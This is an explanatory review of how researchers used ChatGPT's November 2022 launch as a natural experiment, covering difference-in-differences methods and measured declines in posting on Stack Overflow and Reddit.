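# Natural experiments from the launch of ChatGPT: which knowledge work AI replaced and which it complemented

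## What does a product launch let researchers test?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose. OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Even the first version could draft a letter, explain a point of law, translate a page or look for the fault in a piece of computer code. Until then, people had mostly done these things themselves, asked strangers on the internet or paid someone. Economists use the term "knowledge work" for work that produces text, code, images or advice. The release of ChatGPT extended an old question about machines to this kind of work, namely whose work the tool would replace and whose it would make more valuable.

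Comparing people who use ChatGPT with people who don't is a poor way to measure its effects. If translators who use it earn more than those who don't, the tool may have raised their earnings, or the busiest and most adaptable translators may have been the first to try it and would have earned more anyway. Randomised trials avoid this problem by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of a group, and there have been many. *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), puts the productivity gains at 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments, where people do something closer to their ordinary jobs. But these trials measure how quickly or how well a person finishes a task. Whether clients then hire more or fewer people depends on a whole market of buyers and sellers, and researchers can't randomly give ChatGPT to half a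 market.

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes conditions for some groups and not for others, so researchers can estimate its effect by comparing them. A typical example is a new law that applies on only one side of a border. The launch of ChatGPT is another, since it changed a great deal for websites where programmers answer each other's questions and very little for plumbers. Economists and computer scientists have compared more affected and less affected websites, freelance markets and occupations before and after the launch.

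### Why 30 November 2022

A launch date is useful to researchers if the people they study did not expect it. If freelance writers and their clients had known in the summer of 2022 that a free writing tool would arrive in November, some writers would have changed trades early and some clients would have held back orders. Data from the months before the launch would then include part of its effect.

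The timing of ChatGPT's launch suits these studies very well because it surprised even OpenAI's own staff. Willison (2023), a programmer who keeps a blog about AI, quotes an account that many employees did not notice the release and that the highest bet in an office pool on first-week users was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million within five days. Willison (2025) also quotes a *Forbes* report that the company's leaders had shelved the chatbot that autumn and changed their minds only in November, partly because of the excitement around image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The date was therefore not wholly independent of the year's other AI products. But the studies need it to be independent of events on programming websites and in the translation trade, and there is no sign that those influenced OpenAI's choice.

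ChatGPT was also free during its research preview, and the announcement invited readers to try it immediately (OpenAI, 2022). Its underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early in 2022, and OpenAI had already deployed earlier models such as GPT-3. So the launch on 30 November changed who could use AI more than it changed what AI could do. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of home internet browsing, likewise describes the release as a sharp break in households' access to such tools.

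People took up ChatGPT quickly, but its use kept growing for years. ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank, cited figures from the investment bank UBS of 57 million users by the end of December 2022 and probably 100 million a month by the end of January. TikTok had needed about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years. The daily number of visitors more than doubled between December and January, to about 13 million, according to the same UBS note (Cyprus Mail, 2023). Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. If ChatGPT takes work away from people, the loss should therefore build up week by week as more clients and readers switch, and a sudden drop in the first week of December 2022 with no further change would be odd.

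Other releases came close to the launch, and a researcher who looks only at the calendar can mistake their effects for ChatGPT's:

- 21 June 2022: GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, becomes available to all individual developers for $10 a month, as GitHub (2022) announced. Its first beta dates from June 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022).
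- 12 July 2022: Midjourney, which makes pictures from written descriptions, opens its test version to the public.
- 28 September 2022: OpenAI removes the waiting list for DALL-E 2, its own image generator, which by then had more than 1.5 million users, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022).
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
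- 14 March 2023: OpenAI announces GPT-4, a stronger model, for paying ChatGPT subscribers, as Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, reported.

Most of these make worse natural experiments than ChatGPT does. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) describes the image generator's gradual release: 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in March 2022, a thousand new users a week in April, a beta with prices in the summer, and everyone in September. No single date therefore separates the periods before and after its release. Anyone could already make pictures with AI when ChatGPT launched at the end of November, so a fall in illustrators' work during 2023 may owe more to Midjourney and DALL-E 2 than to a chatbot that produced only text.

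GPT-4 causes a different difficulty because its release falls inside the "after" period of nearly every study. It did much better than GPT-3.5 on some tests, such as a simulated bar exam, where OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares university courses where students could easily hand the work to a chatbot with courses where that was harder. It calls the launch "an unexpected and widespread shock" and adds that the tools, students' habits and instructors' rules all kept changing afterwards. Researchers who use the launch date therefore estimate the effect of everything the launch set in motion over the months they observe, not only the effect of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI first released.

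### Substitutes and complements

AI is a substitute for a kind of work if cheaper or better AI lowers the demand for people who do it, and a complement if it raises that demand. Neither definition depends on how much of the work AI can do. In their 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give self-checkout machines and cashiers as an example of easy substitution, and autopilots and pilots as an example of the opposite.

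Many cases are less obvious because AI does some of the work and a person does the rest. Suppose a brochure needs 10 hours of a writer's time, and AI takes over 4 of them, leaving 6. If the AI costs almost nothing, the writer's hourly rate stays the same, and competition forces writers to pass the whole saving on to clients, the price of a brochure falls by 40%.

It is tempting to conclude that writers lose 40% of their hours. That would be right only if clients bought exactly as many brochures as before, and at 60% of the old price they will probably buy more. How many more depends on the price elasticity of demand, written *e* here: roughly, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, purchases grow by a factor of 0.6 to the power of minus *e*. Multiply by the 0.6 of the old time that each brochure now takes, and total human hours,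 as a share of their old level, come to

$$0.6 \times 0.6^{-e} = 0.6^{\,1-e}$$

Starting from 100 brochures a month, and so 1,000 hours of writing, the result runs as follows.

| Price elasticity *e* | Brochures sold | Total human hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 775 | −22.5% |
| 1 | 167 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 215 | 1,291 | +29% |

The tool, the hours it saves and the fall in price are the same in every row. AI is a substitute for brochure writers if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and a complement to them if it is 1.5. Studying what the AI can do wouldn't show which case applies, because that depends on how many more brochures clients order when the price falls.

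The result also depends on the assumptions. If writers keep half of the saving, so that the price falls by only 20%, an elasticity of 1.5 no longer prevents their hours from falling. Clients buy about 140 brochures, which take 839 hours, and writers lose 16% of their hours. If AI takes over all 10 hours, human hours fall to zero however many brochures people buy. The example also leaves out everyone who does not write brochures. Cheaper copy may bring more orders to photographers and printers, so the same AI can complement their work without doing any of it. AI may also create new jobs, such as setting up chatbots for firms.

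Automation can increase employment in a trade at first and reduce it later. According to VoxEU, the average adult in the early nineteenth century owned a single set of clothes, so when machines made cloth cheaper, people bought so much more of it that employment in textile mills grew. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had plenty of clothes. Machines kept lowering the price, but purchases no longer kept pace, and jobs disappeared. Most studies of the ChatGPT launch cover only a year or two, so the elasticity of demand measured in the first months of cheap AI text may be different ten years later.

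Demand for workers can affect their pay as well as their hours. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues distinguish a technology that takes over the easier part of a job, which can raise the pay of the specialists who do the rest, from one that makes an expert's skill available to many more people, which can lower pay even while employment grows. A careful study of a freelance market therefore measures jobs and earnings separately.

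Economists also use "substitute" and "complement" in a narrower sense, to describe how easily a firm can swap machines for workers in its own production. If a firm needs workers and machines in fixed proportions, the two are complements in this sense. A tool that makes each worker more efficient can still reduce employment there, because the firm cannot expand its output to match. Studies that measure hiring or posting provide evidence about the broader sense, which concerns demand.

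### Difference-in-differences, with invented numbers

Suppose a website for programming questions had 1,000 posts a week before the launch and 700 a week some months later, a fall of 30%. Posting might have been falling everywhere, because the economy was weak or people were tired of such sites. To allow for this, researchers pick a second site that ChatGPT should hardly affect. Suppose its posts fell by 10%, from 500 a week to 450. The programming site is the treated group and the second site is the control group. Difference-in-differences is the change in the treated group minus the change over the same period in the control group.

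Had the programming site shared only in the general decline, it would have kept 90% of its posts, or 900. It had 700. The estimated effect of the launch is

$$\frac{0.7}{0.9} - 1 \approx -22\%$$

The comparison uses proportions because the two sites differ in size. The control site lost 50 posts, but there is little reason to expect a site twice as large to lose 50 as well.

Researchers usually do the same calculation with natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. The logarithm of 0.7 is −0.357 and the logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105, so the effect is −0.25 log points, the unit of many published estimates. Small effects are nearly the same in log points and percentages, so −0.05 log points is a fall of 4.9%. The difference grows with larger effects, and −0.25 is a fall of 22%, −0.288 a fall of 25%, and −0.69 a fall of half. The proportional change is *e* raised to the power of the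 coefficient, minus 1, where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the elasticity.

With several control sites and many weeks of data, a regression does the subtraction. The version in del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, a study of the programming site Stack Overflow, is the standard one:

$$\log(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta \times \text{Treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

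The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the number of posts on platform *p* in week *t*. The platform fixed effect, α, is a constant for each site that accounts for its permanent characteristics, such as size. The week fixed effect, λ, is a constant for each week that accounts for whatever happened to all the sites at once, such as Christmas. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of the launch onwards and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient, β, is the effect of the launch in log points. The error term, ε, is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

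In the invented example, the treated site's α is the logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.908. The λ for the later period, which represents the general decline, is −0.105, and β is −0.251. The sum of the three is 6.551, the logarithm of 700 (the rounded figures add up to 6.552).

The hard part is choosing the control group. In the Stack Overflow study, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used programming forums whose users live mainly in Russia and China, where ChatGPT is officially unavailable, and mathematics forums, because the free version was then poor at mathematics. Neither kind is completely unaffected, because people in China can reach ChatGPT through software that hides their location, and some mathematics questions are easy enough for ChatGPT to answer. An effect of the launch on the control group is called a spillover, and it biases the estimate. If the launch also reduces activity on the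 control site, the estimate is too small. In the invented example, if ChatGPT had caused the whole of the control site's 10% fall, the true effect on the programming site would be −30%, but the estimate would be only −22%. If people who leave the treated site move to the control site instead, the estimate is too large.

### Parallel trends, event studies and placebo dates

Everything above depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have moved alike had there been no launch. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't observe 2023 without ChatGPT, but they can check whether the two groups moved alike before the launch. If the programming site had been shrinking by 10% a year faster than the control site since 2018, a gap would have opened in 2023 even without ChatGPT, and a comparison that ignored the earlier trend would wrongly attribute that gap to ChatGPT.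 One remedy is to give each site its own straight-line trend in the regression and see whether the estimated effect, β, remains.

An event study makes the same comparison in more detail. Instead of one β for the whole period after the launch, it estimates the gap between the groups for each week or month before and after, usually setting the gap in the last period before the launch to zero. The estimates before the launch should be close to zero, and if they slope downwards, the groups were already drifting apart. The estimates after the launch show whether the gap opens at once, widens with adoption, or appears only a year later, when something else may be responsible.

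Researchers run the same regression at placebo dates, earlier dates on which nothing launched, to see what effect they would estimate when there is none. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) does this 66 times for groups of Reddit discussion forums and compares the real estimate with the 66 placebo estimates. For the window immediately before the launch, the estimate was −0.142 log points, an apparent fall of 13% that ChatGPT cannot have caused. An estimate at the real launch is evidence of an effect only if it falls clearly outside the spread of placebo estimates.

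When no single unaffected unit resembles the treated one, some researchers build a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unaffected units whose past matches the treated unit's. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) applies this method to the words people use in speech, with six years of data from before the launch. The paper lists three conditions for a causal reading: speakers could not have foreseen the release, the mixture tracks the treated word closely over a long period, and the release does not affect the comparison words. The third condition is the most doubtful, because ChatGPT might change all of language, not only the words it uses unusually often. The same doubt applies to most launch studies.

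The launch gave people access to ChatGPT, but most of the data don't show who used it, so a "treated" person may not have used the tool. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), which compares journal articles by authors from different language settings, acknowledges that both groups could use ChatGPT, that the data don't record who did, and that an article published in 2023 may have been written before the launch. Its coefficient measures the difference in how the two groups changed after 2022, not the effect of using AI.

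### Exposure scores

Researchers can compare websites with one another because ChatGPT can answer the questions on some sites but not others. Occupations are harder to compare because ChatGPT reached accountants, nurses and roofers on the same day. To study whether employees lost jobs, researchers therefore rank occupations by an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. They build these scores by breaking each occupation into tasks and rating each task, with methods that vary a good deal. High-scoring occupations then serve as the treated group and low-scoring ones as the control group, and the rest of the method is the same.

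An exposure score does not measure whether workers gain or lose. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that higher-wage occupations have higher scores, and that it remains unclear whether exposure is good or bad for exposed workers. They also point out that the scores measure what is technically feasible and leave out costs, law and habit, which affect whether a firm adopts the tool. For example, AI can do 4 of the brochure writers' 10 hours whatever their clients are like, so their score is the same whether they lose 22.5% of their hours or gain 29%.

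## How much did ChatGPT reduce posting on Stack Overflow?

Stack Overflow is the largest question-and-answer website for programmers. Anyone can post a question about code, other users answer it without pay, and readers vote questions and answers up or down. Its public archive goes back to 2008 and lets researchers count posts week by week. It was an obvious place to look for an effect of ChatGPT, which answered the same kind of question immediately and privately.

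Posting was falling long before the launch. In a 2024 study, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues count about 110,000 questions and answers a week in early 2016 and 60,000 in 2022, and the weekly total fell by roughly 7,000 each year. In the six months after the launch, it fell from 60,000 to 40,000. They equate this drop with more than five years of the earlier decline, but by their figures it equals a little under three years.

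If the earlier decline had continued, Stack Overflow would have had about 56,500 posts a week at the end of May 2023. It had 40,000, which is 29% fewer. This estimate is crude because the 29% also includes the effect of anything besides ChatGPT that kept programmers from posting that winter.

### The fall relative to four other sites

To remove such common shocks, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT was a poor or awkward replacement. Two of them cover mathematics: Mathematics Stack Exchange takes university-level questions and MathOverflow takes research-level ones. At the time, the free version of ChatGPT scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams. The other two cover programming, one in Russian (a sister site of Stack Overflow) and one in Chinese (a separate site called Segmentfault), for users who cannot officially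 get ChatGPT. Users of these programming sites are more similar to Stack Overflow's users than mathematicians are, but Chinese holidays and the invasion of Ukraine also affect the sites' weekly counts. The result holds without the Russian and Chinese sites.

The study's main window runs from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, with 48 weeks before the launch and 25 after. Starting in 2022 excludes the surge in posting during the first Covid year and the return to trend in 2021, though starting in January 2019 gives similar results. Over the 25 weeks after the launch, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 0.163 log points, or 15%, relative to the four sites. The 95% interval is wide, from a fall of about 5% to one of about 24%.

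Posting fell slowly at first, as one would expect if people adopted ChatGPT gradually. A steady decline began about eight weeks after the launch, and the gap levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023, around the time of a peak in ChatGPT's traffic.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat the 25% reduction as a lower bound, because the launch probably reduced posting a little on the comparison sites too. Posts that people wrote with ChatGPT would also hide some of the drop in human writing on Stack Overflow. But the lower bound holds only if no other event in the same months reduced posting by English-speaking programmers more than posting by users of the other four sites.

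Questions alone fell by 10%, less than posts as a whole, and that estimate is only marginally significant. Answers made up a little over half of all posts, so they must have fallen by nearly a fifth. Experienced and expert users in particular cut back more on answering than on asking. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brings less recognition on a site with fewer readers. If so, part of the loss came from the site shrinking and not directly from people asking a chatbot.

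A survey gives weaker evidence that ChatGPT reduced posting. Stack Overflow surveyed 89,184 developers in May 2023, and those who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar developers who did not. The true difference is probably larger, because the site recruited respondents mainly through its own channels and people who had stopped visiting were the least likely to reply.

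### Why other estimates differ

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared the daily number of questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 with the number in the same months a year earlier. Questions fell markedly after ChatGPT's launch, while posting in Reddit's programming forums did not. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that posting on Stack Overflow fell by roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

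ChatGPT cannot have affected the winter of 2021–22, so this comparison has no spillover. But it attributes to ChatGPT anything else that was new in the winter of 2022–23, whose effects a comparison with other sites would partly remove. Its larger estimated fall over a shorter period is therefore not surprising.

Burtch and colleagues also used a synthetic control made from other popular websites to estimate that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%. Many visitors only read old answers, so visits probably fell more slowly than questions did.

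A third team's estimate has changed the most. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*, reported an average fall in questions of 2.6%. The later journal article, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (2026), uses several research designs and puts the average at 14.09%, with a fall of 27.88% by May 2023. Both papers study the same launch using the same archive, so the fivefold difference comes from the choice of comparison and months. The effect grew over time, so a shorter window gives a smaller average.

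*Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution* (Shan and Qiu, 2025) finds an increase in answers among users who wrote them with AI. These users posted almost 17% more answers a day than users who did not, and their answers were about 23% shorter, according to ExpertFile's *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities* (2026). This can be true while posting falls across the site, because the study measures individual answerers, and AI can help those who remain to answer more while thousands of others stop coming. Very heavy use of AI weakened the gain, which Shan and Qiu attribute to the effort of checking and digesting what the tool produces.

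| Study | Compared with | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Four other sites | Questions and answers | −15% on average, about −25% by late April 2023 |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Four other sites | Questions only | −10% on average |
| Burtch and colleagues | Same months a year earlier | Posts | About −20% within 15 weeks |
| Burtch and colleagues | Mixture of other websites | Daily visitors | −12% |
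| Xue and colleagues, 2023 version | Difference-in-differences | Questions | −2.6% on average |
| *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* | Several designs | Questions | −14.09% on average, −27.88% by May 2023 |
| Shan and Qiu | Users who did not use AI | Answers per user per day | About +17% |

The best-supported estimate is that ChatGPT reduced posting across Stack Overflow by an average of about 15% over the first six months, with the reduction reaching 25 to 28% by May 2023. Two teams using different methods got nearly the same results.

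### The ban on AI-written answers

On 5 December 2022, five days after the launch, Stack Overflow banned content written with ChatGPT, mainly out of concern about accuracy. The concern was reasonable, since 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 of the site's questions contained incorrect information in a later test cited by Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*.

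It is hard to say how many AI-written answers users posted in those five days. Shan, Pienta and Thatcher (2024), in *Investigating the Relative Impact of Generative AI vs. Humans*, ran 60,668 answers through a detector, which flagged 16,715 of them, or 28%. That figure is not very reliable, because OpenAI built the detector for GPT-2, a much older model. Such tools also need a minimum length of text, and the average answer in the sample had 27 words. The flagged answers were about seven words shorter than the rest, which is odd because ChatGPT is known for long replies.

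Because the ban and the launch came within about a week of each other, every estimate of the launch's effect on Stack Overflow also includes the ban's effect. *Unraveling the Impact* tries to isolate the ban's effect by comparing the site with a programming forum on Reddit. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex and received more upvotes, but users posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time. Five days of data are too few to separate a fall in posting caused by the ban from one caused by ChatGPT. The study's other evidence, from Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT and an experiment with 440 people, does more to explain the change in style: contributors make more effort to show that they know their subject when a site restricts AI content.

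Without the ban on chatbot answers, posting might have fallen less, because users would have pasted in thousands of them. Those answers would have raised the count without adding much human knowledge, so the ban makes it easier to measure how far people stopped writing for one another. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relies on the ban to treat the posts that remained on the site as a rough record of human work, but acknowledges that enforcement was imperfect.

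### The decline after May 2023

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their comparison in May 2023 because they no longer trusted the control sites. Other language models had multiplied, including some available in Russia and China, and the models had become much better at mathematics. The raw number of posts kept falling, though more slowly, to about 30,000 a week by May 2024, half the level of two years earlier.

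The latest figures come from Han and colleagues, who used a copy of the archive dated 6 January 2026. Across 30 programming languages combined, the number of questions was about 80% below its pre-launch trend by the end of November 2025. This estimate has no control group. It extends a line fitted to two years of data for three more years, so it includes the effects of everything that changed programmers' habits in that time, including better chatbots and coding assistants built into their editors.

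The size of the archive allows a check on that scale. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted over 58 million posts in early June 2023, and Han and colleagues counted 60.4 million in January 2026. The archive therefore grew by at most 2.4 million posts in 31 months, or under 18,000 a week on average, compared with 60,000 new posts a week before the launch. The true number of new posts would be somewhat higher if old posts were deleted. The weekly count was still around 30,000 in May 2024, so it must have been far below 18,000 by the end of 2025.

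### Which questions disappeared

Posting fell most in the programming languages for which ChatGPT had the most training data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues matched 69 of Stack Overflow's topic tags to programming languages. Posts fell fastest in widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, and languages with more projects on GitHub, where programmers store code, tended to have larger falls (a correlation of −0.45). How well a language pays made no clear difference.

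The pattern within topics is similar. Burtch and colleagues found that posting fell sharply on self-contained coding topics, such as Python, SQL and arrays, but only slightly on Docker, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Answers about these platforms often depend on how a company has set up its systems, which the asker would have to explain to a chatbot at length.

A few topics grew. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's tool for running computations on graphics cards, rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% to 0.150% of Python tags in Han and colleagues' data. Here AI complemented human answers, though on a very small scale, because it created problems that programmers took to other people.

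Studies differ on whether the missing questions were worse than the rest, depending on how they measure quality. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at votes five weeks after posting and found the share of badly rated questions unchanged. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports a substantial rise in average quality, partly because simple and mediocre questions disappeared and partly because the remaining ones improved. People may have used ChatGPT to save time on those remaining questions.

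Questions did become longer and, by one measure, harder. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) compares the year to May 2023 with the year before. The average question had been steady at about 39 lines and reached about 43.5 within six months of the launch, and the code in questions also grew longer. To measure difficulty, the researchers trained a classifier on exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming interviews, which labels its tasks easy, medium or hard. Medium questions became more common and easy ones less common, while the probability of a hard one showed no consistent change. However, LeetCode's hard tasks are mostly algorithm puzzles, whereas Stack Overflow questions are often hard because they involve complicated combinations of software versions and settings, so the classifier may have missed part of the shift.

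Han and colleagues followed the change for three years and found it much larger. They drew 30 Python questions a day, 54,600 in all, and used a language model to sort them into basic, intermediate and advanced, after checking it against 124 questions on which four human annotators agreed. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% before the launch to 6.7% by late November 2025, and that of intermediate questions fell from 53.3% to 35.1%. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Popular topics also lost share to rare ones, a shift the researchers did not find when they repeated the topic analysis for 2019 to 2022. The fall in easy questions was almost entirely in popular topics, where a model would have had many training examples.

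These percentages are shares of a shrinking total, so the number of advanced questions did not necessarily rise. Because their share grew 3.6-fold, their number rose only if the total stayed above 28% of its earlier level.

*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* counts 1,438,850 questions in the year to late May 2022 and 1,203,880 in the following year, a fall of 16%. If questions were arriving at a fifth of the 2021–22 rate by late 2025, in line with Han and colleagues' 80% fall, there would be about 288,000 a year. If the Python shares also held for the whole site, the numbers would be as follows.

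| Difficulty | Questions, year to May 2022 | Yearly rate, late 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 482,000 | 19,000 | −96% |
| Intermediate | 767,000 | 101,000 | −87% |
| Advanced | 216,000 | 155,000 | −28% |

So advanced questions very probably fell in number too, though far less than the others. The published shares do not add up to exactly 100%, but even the reading that gives the smallest fall puts it at about 12%. The remaining assumptions mostly understate the fall, because the trend that questions fell 80% below was already declining, and widely used languages such as Python lost more than the average.

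The number of advanced questions may have risen for a while. In May 2024, halfway through Han and colleagues' three-year period, the site had about half as many posts as before. If the advanced share climbed steadily, it had reached about 34% by then, which would mean about 17 advanced questions for every 100 original posts, slightly more than the original 15. The later fall would then have come in the second half of the period, when stronger models could handle harder questions. No published count confirms that timing.

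### Who still asks and answers

The studies disagree about newcomers. Relative to the Russian and mathematics sites, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts fell by 8% among people who had never posted before, about 22% among those with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and 15% among experts, who had more than 100. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after the launch, and concluded that new users were leaving. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* also reports fewer new users and a stronger effect on inexperienced ones.

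Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define a new user. Someone who registered in 2019 but first posted in 2023 is new if they count earlier posts but established if they count days since registration. Burtch and colleagues also looked only at people asking questions, whereas the 8% covers answers too. The evidence leans towards a loss of beginners, because two of the three teams find one and the questions that disappeared were mostly those beginners ask. But Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' result shows that experienced users also left in large numbers.

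Kim and colleagues classified users with at least ten posts in the year before the launch. They called users consumers if at least 80% of their posts were questions, and producers if at least 80% were answers. Consumers made up 1.2% of all users and producers 2.2%, since about 95% posted too rarely to classify. After the launch, consumers asked fewer questions, and their average number of weekly answers rose by 0.175 per user from about 1.1. Their answers also became more similar to those GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions, which suggests that some of them were using it despite Stack Overflow's ban. Producers asked as many questions as before but posted fewer answers.

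Kim and colleagues' breakdown suggests that ChatGPT turned few askers into answerers. Before the launch, 7,308 consumers answered at least one question, and afterwards only 3,413 did. Those who answered in both periods did so at almost exactly the same pace. The average rose mainly because people who had answered little stopped answering, while 611 who had never answered started.

At the launch, the share of consumers' answers that askers accepted also fell by about 2 percentage points, while the share of producers' answers they accepted rose by 2.3 points. Harder questions and stronger competition do not seem to explain the consumers' loss. The remaining explanations are mistakes in their answers or askers' growing preference for established names. In either case, AI help with writing answers did not close the gap between occasional and practised answerers on this site.

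### Less public text for training models

Programmers can search for and read the questions others post on Stack Overflow, but questions put to ChatGPT become private records that belong to OpenAI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue, among other consequences, that if language models draw people away from the sites they were trained on, the next models will have fewer new human examples to learn from. Existing models learned to program partly from Stack Overflow. The training data for Llama, Meta's early open model, included material from the site and its sister sites, as did The Pile, a widely used public collection of training text.

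Text written by models may not be a good replacement for human writing as training data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare training on it to making a photocopy of a photocopy, and cite experiments in which models trained that way got worse. They also expect the loss to affect companies unevenly, because OpenAI can learn from its users' conversations while a competitor that depends on public data has less to work with each year. In 2024 OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow to use its content, which suggests that human answers kept some commercial value even as people posted fewer of them.

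Posting fell most steeply for basic questions about popular languages, where the archive already holds years of answers and another explanation of a Python loop adds little. Models can also check their code by running it, and they have become much better at programming since 2024 despite the decline in posting. The loss is more serious for new languages and libraries, which have no archive yet. If programmers settle their early difficulties with those in private conversations, there will be no public record of them, and a model trained on few examples of a new tool may steer its users back to older ones. Employers had also used a good Stack Overflow record as evidence of skill, and a private conversation with a chatbot gives answerers nothing similar to show them.

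## Did people also stop writing on Reddit and Wikipedia?

Stack Overflow is a narrow test of whether people stop writing for one another once a chatbot can answer their questions, because its users are programmers, its questions are technical, and its rules leave little room for conversation. Reddit and Wikipedia cover a much wider range of subjects. Reddit is a discussion site with about 121 million users a day and more than 100,000 active communities, each on its own topic. Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that volunteers write and anyone can edit.

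The first studies of Reddit disagreed. Burtch and colleagues repeated their Stack Overflow analysis on Reddit communities about the same programming topics and found no fall in posting up to mid-March 2023, either overall or by topic. They attributed this to social ties, since programmers use Stack Overflow only for information but also go to Reddit for each other's company, which a chatbot replaces less well.

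Gao and Hahn (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on People’s Engagement with Online Advice Communities*, studied communities where people ask about relationships, careers and health. In 17 of them, posting fell by 0.227 posts a day per 10,000 members, or 8.3% of the average of 2.742. This is an early conference paper, with a second analysis and a laboratory experiment still to come. One possible explanation for the fall is that people find it easier to confide in a machine that doesn't judge them. If so, the most personal communities should see the largest drops.

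The two explanations make opposite predictions about grief or relationship forums. Social ties should keep people there, but the wish for privacy should make these forums lose users first. An earlier stage of Gao and Hahn's project, described by the National University of Singapore (NUS), covered 20 communities and supported both explanations. Posts fell less in health communities than elsewhere, but comments fell more.

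### Advice communities against hobby communities

Neither team compared the affected communities with unaffected ones over the same months. Ibrahim and Zaki did so in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, from September 2026. Before looking at any results, they sorted Reddit communities by what a satisfying reply would be:

- 26 advice communities, on subjects such as law, tax, car repair and learning Python, where a good reply is a fact, a procedure or a diagnosis that ChatGPT could supply directly.
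- 29 support communities, on subjects such as grief, divorce and anxiety, where the poster wants another person's understanding.
- 6 curiosity communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask questions for the fun of the answer.
- 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants, where posts are mostly projects, photographs and talk. These are the control group.

They counted each community's posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and from December 2022 to May 2023. Comparing the same calendar months removes seasonal swings. Support communities, for example, usually have about 5% fewer posts from December to May than their average for the year. The second period also ends before June 2023, when many communities restricted posting to protest Reddit's new charges for access to its data.

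Relative to hobby communities, posting in advice communities rose by 0.050 log points, or 5.1%. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so the rise may be due to chance, but the interval excludes an 8.3% fall. Leaving out each community in turn gives estimates between 0.035 and 0.071 log points, so no single community drives the result. Ibrahim and Zaki had calculated beforehand that the design could reliably detect only falls of about 14% or more. The interval was narrower than that calculation implied, but it still includes a fall of 2 or 3%.

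### What the method finds when nothing launched

Ibrahim and Zaki then ran the same comparison at 66 placebo dates before ChatGPT existed, the earliest using data from January 2017. The average placebo estimate measures how fast a type of community was already growing or shrinking relative to the hobby communities.

| Communities | Estimate at the launch | Average of 66 placebo dates | Range of placebo estimates |
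|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12% to +10% |
| Support | −1.8% | +11% | −17% to +27% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% | −25% to −10% |

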